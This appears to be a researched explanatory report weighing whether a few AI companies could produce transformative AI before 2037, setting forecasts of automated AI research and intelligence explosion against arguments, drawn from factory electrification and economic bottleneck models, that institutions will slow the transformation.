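# Whether a few technology firms could produce transformative AI within a decade

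## What the question asks

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The question is whether such AI could exist before the end of 2036, and whether a handful of large technology companies would build it. In July 2026, a group of economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, published a statement titled "We Must Act Now" (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). According to Forbes (2026), the signatories hold that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", and that this could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and in far less time.

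The signatories hedged twice there, on different matters: AI may gain the abilities, and the abilities could then remake the economy. Neither point concerns who would do the building. So the question contains three claims, which can be true or false separately:

1. By the end of 2036 there is an AI system able to bring about a change of that size.
2. A few firms produce it.
3. The world is in fact transformed by it.

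An economist could consistently accept the first claim and reject the other two. She might expect that in 2033 a model will do any job a person can do at a desk, and so accept the first. She might also expect a dozen other companies to match that model within six months and somebody to put an equivalent online for free, and so reject the second. If she also thinks hospitals, courts and building firms will need thirty years to reorganise around the technology, she would reject the third for any date near 2036.

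In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when widely adopted products use it, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. Computer scientists mostly forecast the capability and economists the effects. A researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes the same distinction in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), but also considers the time left until human decisions can no longer change how things turn out. That moment could come before any economic statistic moves, which is one reason to care about when the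 capability first exists, even if its measurable effects take decades.

### How large a change counts

The term comes from Holden Karnofsky, writing for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave the rough definition above and then, because it leaves so much to judgement, a more detailed one. Under the detailed version AI is transformative if it meets any of these conditions:

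- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for instance as surveillance technology or autonomous weapons.

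The second condition covers what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. Someone who uses that condition to forecast "transformative AI" is making the first of the three claims, even though the rough definition sounds like the third. Below, "transformative AI" keeps its rough sense of an effect on the world, and "the capability" means AI able to have that effect.

In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complains that most people take the term to mean something like the "4th industrial revolution" of business conferences, which is usually a much smaller change. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and they shifted far more after the original industrial revolution than they did with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war. Even a serious political effect can fall short of that standard.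 *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) grants that mass surveillance might permanently strengthen authoritarian governments, but still places it far below the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

Muehlhauser adds that Open Philanthropy's forecast for 2036 only required the full effect to be more or less locked in by then, not visible. On this looser reading, the third claim could come true by 2036 even if the economy still looked fairly ordinary.

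Economists prefer to define transformative AI with a number. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses "explosive growth" to mean that gross world product, the output of the whole world economy, grows by more than 30 percent a year. He reports that his colleague Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that raises this growth rate to about 20 to 30 percent, roughly ten times today's rate. The factor of ten has a historical basis. In the data Davidson uses, world growth first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900, so another tenfold increase would bring it to 30 percent. At 3 percent the world economy doubles every 20 to 30 years, and at 30 percent, as Davidson calculates in his shorter *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), it doubles every two or three. Over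 a decade, the economy would grow by about a third at the slower rate and reach nearly fourteen times its starting size at the faster one.

Another proposed threshold is far lower. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal ask for growth in total factor productivity of at least three to five times its historical average. Total factor productivity is the part of output that extra workers and extra capital do not account for. In the United States it has grown by very roughly 1 percent a year, so the threshold would be about 3 to 5 percent. That would be a remarkable boom, but far short of explosive growth. Two people using different thresholds could therefore watch the same decade and disagree about whether the third claim had come true.

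Thresholds based on the share of work that AI can do have a different problem, which is that people find new tasks as machines take over the old ones. The investor Vinod Khosla has suggested a threshold of 80 percent of the tasks in 80 percent of jobs. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024) points out that we have probably already automated more than 80 percent of the work people did in 1800. Karnofsky avoids this problem by tying his list of tasks to a fixed year.

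### Two neighbouring ideas

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches human ability across the whole range of intellectual work, whereas transformative AI is defined by its consequences. Writers disagree about which is the harder standard to meet. Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be the looser term, since a system might enormously speed up one vital area of science while lacking many human abilities. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) sets a somewhat higher bar for transformative AI than for AGI, because the technology must also be applicable across the economy. *The future of AI*, an overview page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, uses both terms for the same threshold.

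Transformative AI and general AI could arrive in either order. An AI that only invented cheap, abundant energy might transform the world without being general, while a general AI might change very little if it cost more to run than a human salary. But wording affects forecasts. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which two descriptions of full human-level automation produced median dates 69 years apart.

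The other neighbouring idea is the singularity. The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the reasoning in a 1965 essay about an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularised the name "singularity" in a 1993 essay. He predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years and that the human era would end soon after. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, traces the idea to the earliest days of the field and takes the possibility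 seriously.

An intelligence explosion now means a period in which AI improves AI so fast that years of progress fit into months or less. It is also called a "singularity", after the mathematical term for a point where a quantity becomes infinite. If the first doubling of ability takes a year and each later doubling takes half as long as the last, any number of doublings fits inside two years. Physical limits would eventually stop the process, and it may never start. Simulations in the *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, range from a jump to superintelligence within months to an explosion that stalls until more computing power arrives.

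An intelligence explosion is an event in AI research, and it could happen in one company's data centres while farms and ministries carried on as before. AI broadly like today's could also transform the economy over several decades without such an explosion.

### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it in two main stages.

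In pretraining, the network receives an enormous body of text, computer code and other material in small pieces and predicts each next piece. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next piece and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction more accurate. Repeating this across trillions of pieces produces a model with very broad knowledge that isn't specialised for any particular task. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, many with results that a computer can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Much of recent models' skill at long, practical work comes from this stage.

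Running the finished model also takes compute, which is the amount of calculation available or used. A developer can copy the parameters onto as many chips as it has and run many copies at once. It can also let each copy calculate for longer on a hard problem, which often gives a better answer. This matters for the second claim in two ways. If models learn to do research, whoever has the most chips can run the most artificial researchers. But anyone who obtains the parameters can also run the model, and some developers publish theirs as open-weight models.

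Compute, algorithms and researchers drive progress from one model to the next. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use compute that could have gone into training. The AI Futures Project uses the term "research taste" for skill at choosing which experiments to run and learning from them. Data is arguably a fourth input. The group's model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms, but its builders concede that data could be more or less of a bottleneck than that.

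Algorithmic progress lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute, so forecasters combine the two in one figure called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress. Suppose a company trained last year's model with 10²⁶ operations. This year it uses four times as many, and its researchers have found methods that need only a third of the operations for the same result. The new run uses 4 × 10²⁶ operations, but last year's methods would have needed 12 × 10²⁶ to match it, so effective compute has grown twelvefold. Even if the company had bought no new chips, effective compute would have tripled. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone would come from algorithmic progress, so a shortage of chips does not by itself rule one out. Effective compute is a simplification, however, because some new methods may produce abilities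 that the old ones would not have reached with any amount of compute.

### Which firms "a few" means

The companies usually listed as frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Sarma and colleagues describe how closely four of them compete. Between 17 November and 11 December 2025, xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a major new model, and each briefly took top positions on capability benchmarks before the next one overtook it.

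The second list is of hyperscalers, the companies that own most of the world's large data centres. They are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle. Google and Meta are on both lists and train their models mainly in their own data centres. xAI has also built its own, on a smaller total scale. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly rented, though both have announced sites built specially for them. OpenAI rents from Microsoft and Oracle, among others, and Anthropic chiefly from Amazon and Google, which also competes with it. The two lists together contain eight companies. Whether power lies with the model developers or the data centre owners depends on which are harder to replace.

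"Produce" is also ambiguous. It could mean only that one of these companies will build transformative AI first or, much more strongly, that nobody else will have anything comparable for years afterwards. Most of the worry about concentrated power depends on the stronger claim.

### Two milestones on the way

Today's models are a long way from transforming the economy, and the term "AGI" does little to mark the stages in between. The AI Futures Project has named some of these stages, and two of them recur throughout the debate.

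The first is the Superhuman AI Researcher. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, place it roughly at the point where a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. An earlier definition, in AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, required a system that does the best human researcher's job thirty times faster, with thirty times as many agents. The newer definition is easier to understand but hard to observe from outside, because it depends on a choice that no company would actually have to make.

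Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work. In the group's December 2025 model, the Superhuman AI Researcher marks the start of a possible intelligence explosion, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives during it. The group admits that its conversion from skill at AI research to skill at everything else is very rough.

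A lesser milestone comes before both, the Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define it as an AI for which the leading company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. On one line, the order is:

today's models → Automated Coder → Superhuman AI Researcher → Top-Expert-Dominating AI → wide use → transformed economy

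People disagree about how far apart the points on this line are. Lifland and colleagues expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down, and give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. They therefore place these two points very close together. Someone who doubts that skill at AI research carries over to law or medicine would place them much further apart.

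The first claim would come true when Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives, or a little earlier, because a system with narrower talents could meet Karnofsky's condition about scientists. The obstacles after that point are different because the definition of Top-Expert-Dominating AI covers only cognitive work. Such a system could design a factory or a drug, but people or robots would still have to build the factory and run the clinical trial.

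## The case that a few firms will do it soon

People who expect a few companies to build transformative AI soon argue mostly from what is already happening inside those companies. The argument has five steps:

1. A model's capability rises with effective compute, and has done so for more than a decade.
2. Compute at the frontier is so expensive that only a few companies can buy enough of it.
3. Those companies' models now do a large part of their AI research.
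4. The research produces better models, which then do more of the research.
5. One or two leading companies therefore automate AI research completely before anyone else, and soon afterwards their AI can do nearly all other cognitive work.

If all five steps hold, a few firms will produce the capability well before 2036. Transforming the economy requires a further step, which this camp argues for less often. However, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicts that superhuman AI will have a larger effect over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had.

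Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, bases his early date almost entirely on the first step. Models improve in regular patterns, called scaling laws, as developers use more computing power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote in June that if these patterns hold for "only a year or two longer", the likely result is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". His forecast requires only that the trend continue, not an intelligence explosion. Most others who expect an early date rely on the third and fourth steps, which could bring the date forward even if spending on chips levelled off.

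### Why AI research might go first

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, would have put superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027. His evidence includes Anthropic's own figures, according to which its model Claude led under 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and more than 26 percent in August.

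AI's progress in mathematics did a lot to change Patel's mind. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in the field, in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that although AI is starting to automate proof, there is very little evidence that it can ask deep questions or open up new fields. Patel thinks this limitation matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand something, so they often value a new concept more than another settled conjecture, whereas an AI company wants a training method that works, even if it doesn't know why. Trying one idea after another would therefore be more useful in AI research. Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models. The researcher Sholto Douglas has argued to him that people could have invented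 it two years earlier.

But AI might become excellent at AI research and stay poor at everything else. Patel admits that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems and still can't edit his videos. He argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that better learning methods spread to other tasks. Researchers built the transformer for translation, but it also worked for images. They first got reasoning models working on school mathematics and simple programs, and the same methods now help in many other fields. He expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and GPT-6 is far better than GPT-3 at almost everything.

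The need for better data complicates this case. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because machine learning researchers got better at filtering it and generating it artificially. They needed no expertise in other fields, so an AI that does machine learning research could take over this work. But the study covered only pretraining on public datasets, and it doesn't show how a model would learn work that people seldom write down, such as running a hospital ward or calming an angry customer.

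### The AI 2027 scenario

The AI Futures Project made the same argument as a story in April 2025. In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds the largest data centres ever built and trains a model with 4 × 10²⁷ operations, 200 times as many as GPT-4 required. Its rivals are three to nine months behind. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) summarises what follows in the story, where AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. The story has two endings, a race and a slowdown. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

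The scenario also includes the strong version of the second claim, in which a few firms build the technology and nobody else has anything comparable. Scott Alexander, one of the writers, argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that if the AI is under control, power by default ends up with a double-digit number of technology magnates and members of the US executive branch.

AI 2027 is named for the year its writers considered most likely, but their median forecasts, with even odds on either side, were later because the range of possible dates extends much further after 2027 than before it. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2028, and others on the team had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

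### How the forecasts moved in 2026

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project introduced a new model that forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the forecasters now expected less help from AI before that point. Coding tools then improved faster than they had expected, and by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

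In August they used three methods to estimate when that milestone would arrive. The method they trust most starts from how much faster AI makes a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo guessed that AI had doubled their speed, that the gain over normal speed was doubling every five months, and that engineers would be working 20 times as fast as normal at the milestone. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

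Another method extrapolates the leading company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The last method extrapolates the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

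All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same few people supplied the guesses behind each method. The AI Futures Project concedes that these forecasters may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Their final medians for the Automated Coder still differed by more than two years. Lifland and colleagues report medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland also put a 10 percent chance on a date after October 2070. Kokotajlo gave the Superhuman AI Researcher even odds of arriving before 2029.

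### The November update

Less than three months later all of them moved to earlier dates, chiefly because of a report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. After three months inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into an AI research acceleration of 1.7, meaning that because of AI, capabilities improve 1.7 times as fast as they used to. (Four-fifths of a doubling, on a logarithmic scale, is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.)

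To make research progress 1.7 times as fast, staff have to become well over 1.7 times as productive. Research also needs computing power for experiments, and faster staff do not add to the supply of chips.

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4 percent chance of such an acceleration by November. The group looked for the reason but reached no firm conclusion. One obvious possible cause is the December 2025 change, which lowered the expected speed-up for the period METR later measured. The 1.7 figure is also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although in August the group had judged that real progress was 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario.

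Lifland and colleagues then estimated in six ways when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

| Method | What it extends | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing and learning from experiments, in a straight line at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Labour gains | Staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
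| Gain per index point | How much each further point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds to the speed of software research | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | A feedback loop, on the assumption that software alone can drive an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulated futures that match an acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026 | Median of February 2027 |

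The research taste method gives July or September, depending on whether the forecasters allow for uncertainty in its settings. The gain per index point gives December if staff reports are accurate, and July if AI provided no meaningful speed-up until the past year. The three methods based on research taste, labour gains and automation levels leave out any further acceleration as AI takes over more of the work, so their dates could be too late. But staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them, which would make the labour estimate too early.

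The filtered model gives the earliest date. The forecasters simulated many futures with different settings and kept the runs in which AI was speeding up progress as much as METR's figures imply. In a typical remaining run, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. The date moved later when the forecasters also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, because most of the remaining runs had been growing faster than that. This filtering relies on the small minority of runs that match an outcome that was very unlikely under the model. Those runs are the right ones to study if the outcome was a fluke, but they may be poor guides to 2027 if the model was badly built.

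Most of the six methods start from figures about one company, Anthropic, so they are not independent of each other, and an error in those figures would shift several dates at once.

Based on these results, the group forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and a 35 to 65 percent chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, provided that nobody deliberately slows down. It had clarified in August that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its members are campaigning for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and the forecast would no longer apply if they succeeded.

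### Christiano and the heads of the companies

Paul Christiano reached a similar view in the same month. He helped invent the standard method of training models on human feedback while at OpenAI, later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Speaking as a private citizen in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He meant systems much better than humans at almost everything, a higher bar than Top-Expert-Dominating AI, so his forecast is closer to the AI Futures Project's than it first appears. He pointed to METR's report and to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems produced in about a month, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

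By April 2025, as Kokotajlo and colleagues noted, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted artificial general intelligence within five years. In July 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI claimed that the singularity had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In a December interview described in Sanders' *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (2026), he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". These claims are hard to reconcile, and neither includes a milestone that an outsider could check. Altman was clearer that there should be limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has also asked for a slower pace, writing in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer.

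These men run companies that profit when investors believe them, but a request to slow down is harder to explain as salesmanship. Company leaders' forecasts have also been more accurate than their reputation suggests. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found the leaders only a little too optimistic.

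### Disagreement about 2027

Mowshowitz thinks the AI Futures Project has gone too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 under 50 percent, "but not so far under", and would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028, even if nobody slows down. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He thinks many of them are making up for having ignored what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their own pace. He adds that small differences in how fast a trend accelerates produce large differences in dates.

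In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo said full automation of AI research was "slightly more likely than not" to happen in 2027, but that it might take until 2028 or 2029.

A slip of two or three years changes little for a question about 2036, but the slow end of the forecasts matters more. In August, Halstead's version of the model gave nearly a 90 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2035. He thought that was too confident and lowered it to 80 percent, leaving a one in five chance that programming, the work AI does best, would not be fully automated by then. He has since moved his forecast earlier, as the others have, largely because of a single report.

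### Where the argument could fail

The argument depends most on the answers to these questions:

- Is AI really what has made research at Anthropic so much faster? Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, suspects that extra computing power for experiments explains about as much of the acceleration as AI does.
- Will faster research keep making research faster when the supply of chips is fixed? Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives an intelligence explosion from software alone a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.
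- Does a Superhuman AI Researcher lead quickly to AI that dominates experts in every other field? METR studied research inside an AI company, so its findings, as Tadepalli points out, are no evidence on this step. Sceptics expect a long wait for data from outside AI research.
- Can the leading company stay ahead? Google DeepMind's newest public models have caught up with its rivals', even though its results on automating research look less dramatic than METR's account of Anthropic. Theft could also close the gap. Christiano told Patel that a powerful system, or the techniques for building it, could well leak or be stolen if a company held it back for safety reasons.
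- Will companies or governments choose to slow down? The forecasts for 2027 assume that they won't, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic are now asking for limits.

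## The case that transformation will take decades

Some people who expect a slow transformation accept that AI may soon be extremely capable, but think institutions will still change slowly. Others doubt that AI will soon be that capable, because they think today's training methods leave out something essential. Many people hold both views, but different evidence bears on each. A laboratory breakthrough would weaken the doubts about training methods but hardly affect the view that institutions change slowly.

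### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument about institutions in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with people and organisations in control throughout. They call this their median outcome but attach no probabilities to it.

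In their account, AI affects the world only after four stages, each with its own speed limit. Narayanan's slides of the same name, for a World Bank conference, give an example of each:

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same few approaches |
| Building products | An AI code editor | Models that can do a task often cannot do it reliably |
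| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Users need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

The gap between a method and a product is easy to underestimate. A model can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work differs from answering exam questions. An agent that books the right flight nine times out of ten is impressive in a test, but few people would let it spend their money unsupervised. Kapoor, Narayanan and their coauthors propose measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy (Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

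Adoption also limits invention. Narayanan argues that models have already learned what they can from the internet and now have to learn by doing, which requires people to use them for real work. His example is self-driving cars, which took decades. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation in its laboratory. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, treats this difference as central to the dispute.

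Adaptation is the least predictable stage because many people have to agree to it. American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the harm from the delay is obvious. Even where a profession adopts AI, the public may gain little. For example, if AI lets the lawyers on both sides of a case write twice as fast, each side may file twice as much.

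In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but almost a year after ChatGPT gained its "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. That share has since grown a great deal, so radiology is a more durable example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years. Forecasters still expect the profession to grow for decades, and Narayanan doesn't attribute this to any particular skill at which radiologists beat AI.

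This year's large gains in AI coding and mathematics barely weaken the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor had already written that effects would be slow "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", and that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis. Only evidence about how AI is used and what effects it has could do that, and such evidence is slow to appear.

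Their position on AI that improves itself has shifted, at least in emphasis. In the 2025 guide they said their framework would hold even if AI could improve itself, and admitted only in a footnote that self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said up front that the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for instance through self-improvement. He still holds that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

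By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were founding a research organisation to study what slows AI's effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and institutions to set the pace of change. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years. They also ask whether computer simulation or different regulation could make testing faster, so on their account the delay depends partly on political choices.

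### What electricity did for factories

The historical model for this argument is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in 1990. Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet in 1900 there was little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, as History News Network recounts. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, according to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of David's findings. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts electricity's share at just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929.

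Factories were slow to benefit from electric motors in large part because of their buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one huge engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts, so owners stacked the machines on several floors around it. At first, owners often used each electric motor to turn a shaft for a whole group of machines and left everything else where it was. The large savings came later, when every machine had its own motor. A factory could then spread over a single floor, with the machines in the order the work required, and its managers could alter one department without stopping the others. But this usually meant building a new factory, and it did not pay to replace an old one that still worked. Many owners made the change only in the investment boom of the 1920s.

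American factories took 38 years from the first generating stations to draw half their power from electricity, and productivity surged after that. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. The same 38-year interval, counted from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, would end in 2060.

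We have good reasons not to treat 38 years as a constant. Electricity became much cheaper around 1914 to 1917, partly because utilities escaped regulation by town governments. The end of mass immigration from Europe also pushed industrial wages up by 50 to 70 percent relative to prices, which changed how firms hired and organised workers. David himself stresses in *Computer and Dynamo* that such transitions depend on circumstances. A firm can also adopt AI for desk work without constructing a building. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

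Electrification had its fastest effect in the 1920s, when productivity across the whole private economy rose by about 22 percent, or 2 percent a year. That is below the 3 to 5 percent a year that Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal require for AI to count as transformative, a threshold that only manufacturing would have met.

### Why the last tasks matter most

Economists have a more general explanation for slow change that doesn't depend on old factories. Most products require many different tasks, and doing more of one seldom makes up for doing less of another, so the scarcest task limits output.

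Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a day. Each unit requires ten tasks, and ten people work on each task. AI then takes over nine of the tasks at almost no cost. In the best case, the 90 people it replaces all move to the remaining task. With 100 people on that task instead of ten, the firm makes 1,000 units a day, a tenfold increase. Further improvements in the AI's nine tasks can't raise output beyond that.

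The result is far worse if the firm cannot speed up the remaining task, perhaps because it requires a licence that only the original ten people hold. The firm then still makes 100 units a day, although it no longer needs the other 90 workers. If the ten can work 50% faster, it makes 150.

A tenfold rise over ten years would still mean growth of about 26 percent a year, which is within the range Cotra used to define transformative AI. So bottlenecks prevent a transformation by 2036 only if AI takes much longer to reach 90 percent of tasks, or if people cannot easily move to the tasks that remain.

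Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the scarce tasks "weak links" and express the idea in a standard formula:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount done of each task, and σ measures how easily more of one task can replace another. When σ is below 1, output stays finite even if every task but one becomes infinitely plentiful. The worked example corresponds to a σ close to zero, where no replacement is possible. With a σ of one half, the same example gives a hundredfold rise if everyone moves to the last task and a tenfold rise if nobody does. The ceiling therefore depends heavily on σ, which is hard to measure.

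Jones and Tonetti, economists at Stanford, first applied their model to the past. If American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 percent of the productivity growth they achieved by 2023. Most of that growth came from shifting tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. In their simulations of the future, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues the broad pattern of past automation. If the whole economy automates as the computer industry did, growth explodes and incomes in the model become infinite, but only around 2060, when the last tasks holding back growth are automated.

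The results are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms automated in each year, a step they call "heroic". More importantly, both simulations base the pace of automation on historical data. Neither includes the kind of AI that the AI Futures Project expects, which would learn nearly all cognitive work within a year or two.

Earlier estimates were much lower. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu suggested that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, or about 1 percent in total. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year, or about 7 percent in total. Both estimates predate the coding agents of late 2025 and are now more useful as history than as forecasts for 2036.

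### If AI does the adopting

Most of the delays in these accounts come from people having to learn a tool, trust it and rearrange their work around it. An AI able to do any remote job would need much less of their help. It could read a company's files overnight and start work like a new employee. It could also staff a new company, which could take customers from older firms without waiting for them to reorganise. Factory owners in the 1920s had to build new plants, whereas an accounting firm run by AI would mainly need computing power. If automated AI research soon produces such an AI, as Mowshowitz expects, the speed at which people learn will no longer limit how fast office work changes.

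*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's impact may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that the dispute depends entirely on whether AI can keep acquiring skills until it can do everything that people can do. If it can, firms will not need people for any task.

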